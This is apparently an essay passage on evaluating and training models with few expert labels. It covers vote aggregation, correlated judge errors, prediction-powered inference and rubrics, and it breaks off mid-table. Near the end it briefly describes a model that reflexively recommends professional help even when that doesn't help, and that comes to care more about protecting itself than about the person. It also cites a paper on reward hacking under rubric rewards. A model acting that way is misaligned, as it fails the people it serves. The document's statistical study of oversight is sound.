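The study covers only 41 exam attempts, but it suggests that a team should calibrate its threshold on the exact procedure it will deploy. A threshold set on complete transcripts could be badly wrong for a judge that grades turn by turn, even with the same model and grading rules. The choice of human grader matters too. One of the two authors who graded the exams was more lenient than both later AI gradings. The other, who had designed the system and its grading rules, was stricter and closer to the AI gradings.

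## Training on many cheap labels and a few expert ones

A team can also have several cheap judges label every output, rather than relying on one final judge for each as a cascade does. It combines their votes into training labels and uses its few expert labels to find out which judges to trust. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the team can estimate each judge's accuracy without knowing any correct answers.

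### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response.

Suppose judges A, B and C each label 100 code changes as safe or unsafe, and half of the changes are actually unsafe. The table shows how they voted and the estimated chance that the majority is right.

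| Votes | Changes | Majority right, first estimate | Majority right, final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| A and B against C | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| A and C against B | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| B and C against A | 13 | 68% | 38% |

The estimates come from these steps:

1. Treat the majority as correct. A voted with it on 87 changes, and B and C on 79 each, so their accuracies start at 87%, 79% and 79%.
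2. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each majority is to be right. When B and C outvote A, the chance that they are right and A is wrong is proportional to 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.13 = 0.081. The chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.081/(0.081 + 0.038), or 68%.
3. Recalculate each judge's accuracy, weighting the changes by these probabilities. A falls to 85%, and B and C fall to 74%.
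4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

They settle at 90% for A and 70% for B and C. From the seventh round on, A's vote outweighs B's and C's combined. The combined labels are then right on about 90 changes, compared with 87 for majority voting. This kind of calculation, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", is known as expectation–maximization, or EM.

The information comes from how often the judges agree. Two judges with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

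2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

A agrees with B on 66% of the changes and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 58%. The left-hand sides are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, so (2a − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32/0.16 = 0.64 and A's accuracy is 90%. An accuracy of 10% would fit equally well, so the method has to assume that the judges are right more often than wrong.

The full model gives each judge a *confusion matrix*, which lists how often the judge gives each label to items of each true class. This matters for a judge that often passes insecure code but rarely rejects safe code. If μᵢ(l, c) is the probability that judge i gives label c to an item of class l, and zᵢⱼ is that judge's label for item j, step 2 becomes

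P(item j is in class l) ∝ Πᵢ μᵢ(l, zᵢⱼ),

when all classes are equally common. Step 3 sets μᵢ(l, c) to the share of class-l items that judge i labeled c, counting each item by its probability of being in class l. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, point out that a bad starting point can lead EM to a wrong solution. They first split the judges into three groups and estimate each group's average confusion matrix from patterns of agreement, much like the calculation above, then start EM from the result.

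Two judges give a team only one agreement rate from which to estimate two accuracies, so the team also needs some correct answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models this way, using 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. *REALM* (2026) applies the idea during fine-tuning, learning each annotator's expertise along with the language model's parameters.

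### Rules in place of labels

Experts can also write rules that label outputs automatically. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name, in which an expert writes short programs called *labeling functions*. Each one labels some of the items and abstains on the rest. The method allows the rules to be inaccurate and contradict each other, because it estimates their accuracy from how much they agree.

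With data programming, expert effort doesn't have to grow with the dataset. Under the paper's assumptions, reducing the error to ε requires a fixed number of rules and on the order of 1/ε² unlabeled items, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary training requires a number of hand-labeled items that grows at the same rate. One of the assumptions is that an item's features reveal nothing about its class beyond what the rules' votes reveal.

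*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a working system. One task was to find sentences reporting that a chemical causes a disease. One rule labels a sentence "yes" if the word "causes" is between the chemical and the disease, "no" if the disease comes first, and otherwise leaves it unlabeled. Snorkel combines the rules' labels into a probability for each sentence and trains a classifier on these probabilities. If the probability of "yes" is 0.8, the training loss is 0.8 times the loss for "yes" plus 0.2 times the loss for "no". The classifier can learn more than the rules contain. It correctly identified a sentence about muscle weakness after magnesium that all 33 rules had left unlabeled.

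Weighting the rules by their estimated accuracy helps most when each item gets a moderate number of votes. With very few votes, the rules rarely conflict, and with very many, a simple majority is usually right. Across six tasks, classifiers trained on Snorkel's weighted labels scored 0.5 to 5.5 points higher than those trained on a plain average of the votes.

In a user study, 14 researchers with little or no experience of Snorkel spent a day learning the system, including two and a half hours writing rules. Their models averaged an F1 score (a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall) of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of crowd labels. At ten seconds per label, that was about 2,500 labels. If each label took an expert two hours, seven hours would produce only three or four, and the case for rules would be much stronger. But the expert must be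 able to write the rules, and this isn't possible for tasks such as checking whether a proof is valid, which no simple text pattern can show.

### Errors that judges share

All of this depends on the mistakes being independent. Suppose that B and C in the earlier example are copies of the same model. They are still right 70% of the time, but they always agree, while A agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The same formula gives (2a − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32/1, so A's estimated accuracy drops to 66% and the estimates for B and C rise to 100%. The combined labels follow B and C and are right on 70 changes, although A alone would have been right on 90.

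*Snorkel* gives a more extreme example. Five rules always vote identically and are right half the time, while five others vote independently and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten rules are independent estimates the accuracy of the identical rules at 100% and that of the others at 50%. Snorkel therefore looks for pairs of rules with suspiciously similar votes and accounts for the overlap. This helps with near-duplicates, but if almost every source makes the same mistake, their votes look the same as if they were all correct.

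Language models share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions that 100 people had each answered. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested open-weight and frontier judges on pairs of model responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) tested a panel that labels e-commerce data. All three summarize the overlap by the number of independent votes that would carry the same information,

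n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, first dataset | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). The three frontier judges were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, even though they came from different providers.

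The effective number of votes doesn't measure accuracy, though. Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel of 11 frontier and open-weight judges had an effective 3.8 votes, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. A few good judges with overlapping errors can outperform a more varied panel that includes weaker ones.

On Kohli's first dataset, the majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. If the judges had the same individual accuracies but made independent errors, it would have been right about 94% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than majority voting, at 70.7%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

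The team can use a small set of expert labels to measure how much the judges' errors overlap. It marks each judge right or wrong on the same items and correlates the marks. In Kohli's data, the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items. Fewer labels can be enough to settle a specific doubt. In the example with copied judges, A is right on 79% of the changes where it disagrees with B and C. If experts labeled ten such changes, most of the labels would favor A about 96% of the time. But labels on disagreements can't show errors that all three judges share, so experts also need to check some unanimous verdicts.

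Finding shared errors is easier than removing them. Kohli used correct answers to weight each judge by its accuracy, but this barely improved on majority voting. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted labels per dataset to choose between majority voting and methods that discount overlapping votes. The procedure selected majority voting on each of eight factuality datasets. When every judge gets a yes-or-no question wrong, no weighting can recover the right answer, so experts have to correct those items.

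### Weaver

Combining weak judges worked much better in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025). Its system, Weaver, chooses among a language model's answers by combining scores from up to 33 verifiers, which are reward models and automated judges. It converts the scores into yes-or-no votes, drops uninformative verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree with each other.

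In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four math, science and general-knowledge benchmarks:

| Method of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Average ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

Weaver needs correct answers for only 1% of the questions, sometimes as few as five to ten questions. It uses them to estimate overall statistics, mainly the share of answers that are correct, and estimates the verifiers' accuracies from their votes. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead fitted the weights directly to 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by about 20% on average compared with weights fitted to all the labels. With a few expert labels, one can estimate a single share much more accurately than 33 weights.

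Weaver succeeded even though it also assumes that the verifiers err independently. One likely reason its results differ from Kohli's is that its verifiers varied more in quality. Their success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, while the error rates of Kohli's judges on the first dataset ranged only from 28% to 36%, so weighting them could help little. Weaver's task is also easier, because it needs to find only one good answer among 100 and can misjudge many of the others. Its gains still shrank as more verifiers were added, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

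Running dozens of verifiers takes a lot of computing. A small model with 400 million parameters, trained to predict Weaver's combined scores, kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computing for verification. The benchmarks used have definite answers, and verifiers may share more mistakes on work that doesn't, such as treatment plans.

### Three regimes of quality and quantity

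Weaver takes the supply of expert labels as given. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how many a team should buy when it could spend the same money on weaker labels. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. Llama-3 8B trained first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels for other examples. Averaged over five yes-or-no tasks, the best plan depended on the budget:

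- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. The team can't afford enough labels of either kind, so it should get as many as possible.
- From $256 to $512, a mixture was best. Weak labels bring the model most of the way, but each additional one soon adds little, and the remaining money is better spent on correct labels.
- From $1,024, it was best to buy only correct labels, because the team could afford enough of them to finish training.

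Results for three of the tasks show how the best mixture changed.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A $257 budget with 90% weak labels buys roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so about half of the money still goes to correct labels. At $1,025 with 30% weak labels, only about 4% of the money goes to them, which is close to buying correct labels alone.

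Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 to 1,024 labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, though differences in training may explain part of that result. Mallen and Belrose think these models already learned the answers in pretraining, and that the labels mainly show them which question to answer. A model that has to learn a new skill would probably need more labels.

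The dollar thresholds don't apply directly to expert oversight. The tasks were simple classification, and the small model that supplied the weak labels had been trained on 8,000 correct ones, whose cost the budgets left out. A team that can afford only 64 expert labels doesn't have another 8,000 to train a cheap labeler. The price gap can also be far wider than ten to one. If an expert review costs $300 and an automated judgment costs a cent, 30,000 cheap labels cost as much as one expert label. Price then hardly limits how many cheap labels a team can use, and the main concern is whether they improve the model at all.

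### Model-made labels first, human labels second

More recent work uses cheap labels that need no such training set. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, adapted a small hate-speech classifier to new datasets. They prompted LLaMA-3 8B to label posts and trained the classifier on the high-confidence labels. They then bought human labels in batches and retrained on both kinds, replacing the model's label wherever they had a human one.

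The table shows AUC averaged over six pairs of datasets, with posts chosen at random for human labeling. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one.

| Human labels | With LLaMA-3 labels | Human labels only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.861 | 0.672 |
| 200 | 0.865 | 0.765 |
| 1,000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| 2,000 | 0.899 | 0.891 |

Adding the model's labels to 200 human labels raised the AUC from 0.765 to 0.865. Training on the model's labels alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so the human labels added little. Human labels became more useful as their number grew, and with 2,000 of them, the benefit of adding the model's labels had almost disappeared.

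The quality of the labeling model mattered a lot. About 22% of LLaMA-3's confident labels were wrong, compared with 41% for the much weaker OLMo-1B. Adding OLMo-1B's labels to 200 human labels raised the AUC by only 0.032, and adding them to 2,000 lowered it by 0.003. On another dataset, even the best combination with OLMo-1B's labels did worse than human labels alone.

Which posts people labeled mattered much less. At 200 labels, results differed by less than 0.01 between selection rules. LLaMA-3's label was wrong on 39.7% of the posts where it disagreed with the classifier, compared with 25.5% of randomly chosen posts, but having people label the posts with disagreements didn't consistently produce a better classifier.

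The human labels also have to reflect the cases the classifier will be used on. On one dataset's official test set, the combined method stayed below the AUC of 0.763 that LLaMA-3 reached alone, even after 2,000 human labels. The official training and test sets label posts containing certain hashtags and terms as hateful at different rates, so a classifier trained on labels from one may learn the wrong pattern for the other.

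### When cheap labels err in one direction

Random errors in cheap labels tend to average out in a large dataset, but errors in one direction don't. On one of Shubeli and colleagues' datasets, LLaMA-3 got 35.2% of its confident labels wrong, and 99% of those errors were harmless posts labeled hateful. More labels from the same model would repeat that mistake.

Suppose experts approve 50% of answers written in a flowery style, while an automated judge approves 90%. A team pools 100 expert labels on these answers with the judge's labels and counts them all equally. With 100 of the judge's labels, the pooled approval rate is 70%. With 900 it is 86%, and with 9,900 it is 89.6%. Adding more of the judge's labels moves the trained model further from the experts' view.

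There is a limit to what biased labels are worth, however many a team collects. If the judge's average is off by b, and individual expert labels have variance σ², an unlimited supply of the judge's labels is about as informative as

σ²/b²

expert labels. For approval rates near 50%, σ² is 0.25. A bias of 5 percentage points makes the judge's labels worth about 100 expert labels, but the 40-point bias in the example makes them worth fewer than two. A team with 100 expert labels would gain a lot from the first judge and almost nothing from the second, and should weight their labels accordingly.

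The team therefore has to measure how many of the judge's errors are wrong approvals and how many are wrong rejections. Experts can label a random sample of the judge's approvals and another of its rejections, broken down by kind of output where bias seems likely. If nearly all the errors are wrong approvals, the rejections can go into training as they are, and most of the remaining expert time should go to approvals.

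The team can also use the sample to decide how far to discount the judge's labels. If experts uphold only 60% of its approvals of flowery answers, the team can train on a probability of 0.6 for those answers instead of a firm "yes", as Snorkel does with its combined votes. This corrects the average but doesn't show which approvals are wrong, so the model still needs expert labels on individual flowery answers to learn which ones deserve approval. Training on cheap labels first and expert labels last, as Mallen and Belrose did, keeps the cheap labels from outweighing the expert ones in the final stage.

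To decide whether to use the cheap labels, a team can train one model with them and one without, then compare the two on held-out expert labels. OLMo-1B's labels would pass this test with 200 human labels but fail it with 2,000, so the comparison is worth repeating as the team collects more expert labels.

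## Measuring performance with few expert labels and many model judgments

A small set of held-out expert labels gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of a model's performance. If a model's outputs pass 74% of the time, an estimate from 200 labels has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish that model from one that passes 78% of the time. An automated judge can grade 10,000 outputs with almost no sampling error, but any bias in its grades remains in the average. Several methods use the judge's grades for precision and the expert labels to remove the bias.

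### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in the journal *Science* in 2023. Let Y be the expert's verdict on an output (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and Ŷ the judge's. Then

E[Y] = E[Ŷ] + E[Y − Ŷ].

The team estimates the first term from a large set of outputs that only the judge has graded, and the second from a small random set that both the judge and experts have graded.

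Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. Experts label another 200, chosen at random, and find that the judge wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed 4. The average difference between the expert and judge labels is (4 − 16)/200, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 74%.

The variance of the estimate is the sum of the variances of its two terms. The judge's average contributes 0.8 × 0.2/10,000 = 0.000016. The difference Y − Ŷ is −1 for 8% of outputs, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and its average over the 200 expert-labeled outputs contributes 0.0964/200 = 0.000482. The standard error is the square root of the total, about 2.2 percentage points. Experts alone would need about 390 labels to match that, nearly twice the 200 used here.

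Almost all of the remaining error comes from the 200 expert labels. Having the judge grade another million outputs would barely change it.

PPI can also be worse than ignoring the judge. Suppose a better model passes 95% of the time, and the judge wrongly fails 10% of the model's outputs and wrongly passes 2%. The expert verdicts vary less than the differences between the expert and judge verdicts, so the standard error would be 1.5 points with expert labels alone and 2.4 points with PPI.

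### How much weight to give the judge

PPI++, a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, avoids this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(p − pₘ).

Ȳ is the experts' pass rate on the labeled sample, pₘ is the judge's pass rate on the same sample, and p is the judge's pass rate on the large set. If the judge passes 82% of the labeled sample but only 80% of the large set, the sample was probably a little easy, and the estimate comes down by 2λ points. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With m labeled outputs and n others, the best weight is

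λ = [n/(n + m)] × Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ).

If the judge passed 160 of the 200 labeled outputs in the main example, λ is 0.78 and the standard error falls slightly, to 2.1 points. For the model that passes 95% of the time, λ is 0.20 and the standard error is just below the standard error from expert labels alone.

The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of expert labels that the combination is worth as

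m/[1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)],

where N is the total number of outputs. In the example ρ² is 0.53, so 200 labels are worth about 420. From simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the gain is around 1.5-fold, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2.

Wang and Li (November 2026) show what can happen without tuning in *Beyond Hard Labels*. They used three language models to label text, then estimated quantities such as how the share of hate speech differs between platforms. They compared the models' verdicts with the probabilities the models gave for each category. They also tried a learned correction, which uses the human labels to fit a small model that predicts the human verdict from the language model's output. The table gives the typical error in percentage points across the three models.

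| Method | Hate speech | Protest events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Full-weight correction, verdicts | 5.67–6.25 | 5.21–5.40 |
| Full-weight correction, probabilities | 4.84–5.78 | 4.38–4.53 |
| Learned correction, probabilities | 4.66–4.81 | 4.09–4.30 |

Using the language models' plain verdicts at full weight made every one of these estimates worse. The learned correction helped, and with it roughly 15% to 40% fewer human labels would give equally good estimates. Using probabilities instead of verdicts in the learned correction saved between 0 and 12% of the labels, a small saving that requires no extra human work.

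### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's *sensitivity* q₁, the share of good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* q₀, the share of bad outputs that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

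and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the main example, experts pass 148 of the 200 outputs. The judge passes 144 of those and fails 36 of the 52 bad ones, so its sensitivity is 97.3% and its specificity is 69.2%. The formula again gives 74%, but this estimate is less precise.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Worth in expert labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 80% | 0.4 | – (biased) |
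| Experts alone | 74% | 3.1 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 74% | 3.0 | 220 |
| PPI | 74% | 2.2 | 390 |
| PPI++ | 74% | 2.1 | 420 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and large samples, PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method can beat a well-tuned PPI++. Rogan–Gladen's weakness is its denominator. For a judge with 60% sensitivity and specificity, the denominator is 0.2, which multiplies every error in the numerator by five. In simulations with such judges, the Rogan–Gladen confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

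Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 41 to 49 human labels for each pair. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The human labels alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, agreed with the voters too weakly to reduce the number of human labels needed.

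Modeling the judge's errors explicitly is still useful because the estimated error rates show what is wrong with the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit, at some loss of statistical power compared with PPI. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs. The judge would then flag 30% of the outputs from a model exactly at the limit. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, it could certify a model (with a 5% risk of error) when the judge flagged fewer than 29.2% of 10,000 outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 24%. If it has to estimate the error rates from 100 human labels, the cutoff drops to 25.0%, or a true failure rate of about 19%. A test on the 100 human labels alone would require an observed failure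 rate below about 18%, so most of the judge's potential benefit is lost when its error rates are estimated from so few labels.

### The twofold limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, debiasing the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

The formula for ρ² shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the model fails on a share ε of its outputs, and the judge's verdict is wrong at least that often. The most useful judge of this kind catches every failure and makes all its errors as false alarms, on another ε of the outputs. Only half of its flags are then real. This gives

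ρ² = (1 − 2ε)/[2(1 − ε)],

and even with unlimited judge verdicts, each expert label is worth

1/(1 − ρ²) = 2(1 − ε)

ordinary ones. For a model that fails 10% of the time, that is 1.8. It approaches 2 as failures become rarer, but never reaches it. In the main example the judge could slightly more than double the value of the labels because it was wrong on 10% of outputs, while the model failed on 26%.

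The limit matters most for the strongest models, because a developer evaluating its best model usually has no better model to act as judge. A judge that has a reference answer or can run tests may still be more accurate than the model. For proofs and treatment plans, which have no reference answer, a team should plan on saving less than half of the expert labels.

### Labeling where the judge is likely to be wrong

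The calculation above assumes that experts label a random sample. If the judge in that example flags 20% of outputs and never misses a failure, experts could label only flagged outputs. With 200 labels and a model that fails 10% of the time, the standard error would be 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 for PPI++ on a random sample. But if the judge missed failures in 2% of the outputs it didn't flag, the estimated failure rate would be 1.6 points too low, and no one could detect the error from the data.

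*Active statistical inference*, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, gives every output some chance of an expert label, and a higher chance where the judge is more likely to be wrong. The 1/p weighting used for spot-checks corrects for the unequal chances. The best probability of a label is proportional to the square root of the chance that the judge is wrong, as in importance sampling.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 2.5% of the 8,000 outputs where it is confident and on 40% of the 2,000 where it is unsure. The chance of labeling an output should scale with the square root of its error rate. The unsure outputs have 16 times the error rate, so each should be four times as likely to get an expert label. With 200 labels, that means 100 for each group. The standard error of the performance estimate is then about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for random labeling. If the judge's confidence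 is meaningless and it errs on 10% of both groups, the same plan gives a standard error of 2.6 points, which is worse than random labeling. This happens because most errors are now among the confident outputs, where only one in 80 is labeled and each error found therefore counts 80 times.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared such methods with plain stratified sampling, which sorts outputs into ten bins by the judge's score and has people label the same share of each bin. In the main example, labeling 160 of the passed outputs and 40 of the failed ones would already give a standard error of 2.1 points, as good as PPI++.

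After this stratification, adding a PPI-style correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% on their main datasets. A robust version of active inference beat random labeling within its own procedure for 18 of 19 question-answering systems, but it beat the simple stratified average for only four. Another adaptive method used a pilot batch of labels to allocate the rest. It gave more accurate estimates than allocating by scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On human preference data, it helped in only one of eight settings. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the simple method, and I agree for most teams, since it needs no pilot batch and can't go badly wrong.

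Comparisons between models are harder to analyze when earlier votes determine which pair people see next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, adapt PPI to this case by weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection. Model rankings can be imprecise, and an October 2026 snapshot of one public math leaderboard could place its top model only somewhere between 1st and 29th. In synthetic tests, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% with no loss of precision. Sargent and colleagues also prove that, when human preferences are noisy, precision improves at the usual rate only if the rate of sampling human votes on a pair does not fall to zero.

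### Splitting a budget between strong and weak raters

A team that can generate as many outputs as it likes has to decide what share of them experts should label. Let V be the variance of the expert's verdicts, M the average squared difference between the two raters (the error rate, for pass-or-fail verdicts), and c_w and c_s the prices of a weak and a strong rating. For random labeling with full-weight PPI, the share that minimizes the variance for a fixed budget is

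π = √[(c_w/c_s) × M/(V − M)].

In the main example, V is 0.19 and M is 0.10. If an automated judgment costs a cent and an expert review costs $50, experts should label about 1.5% of outputs. If crowd workers replace the automated judge, with the same accuracy but at $1 per judgment, experts should label about 15%. A budget of $10,000 then gives a standard error of 2.3 points with the automated judge, 2.5 with the crowd workers and 3.1 with experts alone. Paying 100 times more per weak judgment raises the standard error only slightly because expert labels take up most of the budget in both cases.

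When M is larger than V, the weak rater isn't worth using at full weight, even if it is free. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives policies for choosing which outputs go to the expensive rater, and finds that their success depends on the weak rater's overall error, the variance of the strong rater's judgments, and how unevenly the weak rater's errors are spread. If the errors are spread evenly across outputs, a policy gains nothing by being selective.

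### Small samples

These methods all have to estimate the judge's errors, and a handful of labels may not be enough to do that. Arawjo cites earlier work in which PPI with very few labels sometimes did worse than the labels alone. He recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, with an absolute minimum of 15. At two hours a label, 30 labels take 60 expert hours for each model.

If a judge agrees with experts on all 30 labeled outputs, PPI estimates the judge's error as exactly zero and reports a misleadingly narrow interval, even though, by the rule of three, the judge could still be wrong on up to 10% of outputs. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labeled set, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails.

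The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores could report differences that didn't exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, even at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect). On five-point ratings, the risk was highest at agreement levels that researchers usually call almost perfect. This is plausibly because a consistent judge's scores have little random noise to mask a small bias, so in a large sample the bias looks like a real effect.

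Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*) stabilize estimates from small samples by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This introduces a small bias but reduces the variance. It lowered the mean squared error by up to 9%, and a version that handles outputs separately according to the judge's confidence lowered it by up to 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

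### Reusing labels and judges that change

Rogan–Gladen seems to need far fewer expert labels than PPI when a team evaluates many models. It uses the labels to measure the judge's accuracy rather than the model's, so a team might calibrate the judge once and reuse the result for every new model. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing calibration data between models can make a comparison less accurate than using the judge's raw verdicts. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with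 separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval also missed the true value. Reusing one model's labels for both models in PPI++ doesn't help, because Fiedler shows that the weight needed to remove the bias turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Labels can also lose their value for measurement if a team uses them to improve the judge. If someone adjusts the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the experts on the 200 labeled outputs, it will agree with them less on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the judge on separate data.

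A judge may change when its provider updates the model behind it, even if its users change nothing. A falling score could then mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed *anchor set* of outputs with human labels. The outputs and labels stay the same, so only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the human ones. This method detected a real version change in all 60 test runs. The common alternative, a standard significance test repeated with every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

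An anchor set won't detect drift caused by training, because training changes the outputs, not the judge. If the judge in the main example still passed 80% of outputs, but wrongly passed 14% of all outputs instead of 8%, the true pass rate would be 68%. A correction based on the old labels would still give 74%, with the same standard error.

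## Expert-written rubrics and principles

An expert can write down the standard once and let an automated judge apply it to any number of outputs, including future ones, instead of labeling each output individually. Snorkel's labeling rules work similarly, but a language model can follow criteria written in ordinary prose, so an expert can describe qualities that no text pattern would catch.

Suppose an expert takes three hours to write a *rubric* for one prompt, and would take 15 minutes to grade each answer by hand. The rubric pays for itself after 12 answers, because 12 × 0.25 = 3 hours. In general, if writing takes H hours and grading takes t hours, the break-even point is

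n = H/t.

This assumes that the judge applies the rubric as the expert would and that the rubric contains everything the expert cares about, but both assumptions are often false.

### Principles for every prompt

Experts can cover the most training data by writing principles that apply to every prompt. In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model uses short written principles to choose between two answers, and its choices replace human labels of harmfulness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces today's rubric rewards to this method.

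In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, work that people would otherwise have to do. Anthropic does not report there how many human labels this saves.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain why they mostly avoided strict rules. Rules make violations easy to spot, but the people who write them often fail to anticipate a situation. A model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might also conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The constitution therefore keeps absolute rules for a few high-stakes cases and relies on judgment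 elsewhere. Askell and colleagues accept that this makes behavior harder to predict and evaluate.

General principles are less useful for grading expert work. A criterion such as "the treatment is safe" doesn't help a judge that can't distinguish safe treatments from unsafe ones, so experts also write rubrics for individual prompts.

### Scoring two answers

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their baby has a fever. A doctor might write the following rubric, in which the negative weight penalizes a dangerous recommendation.

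| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
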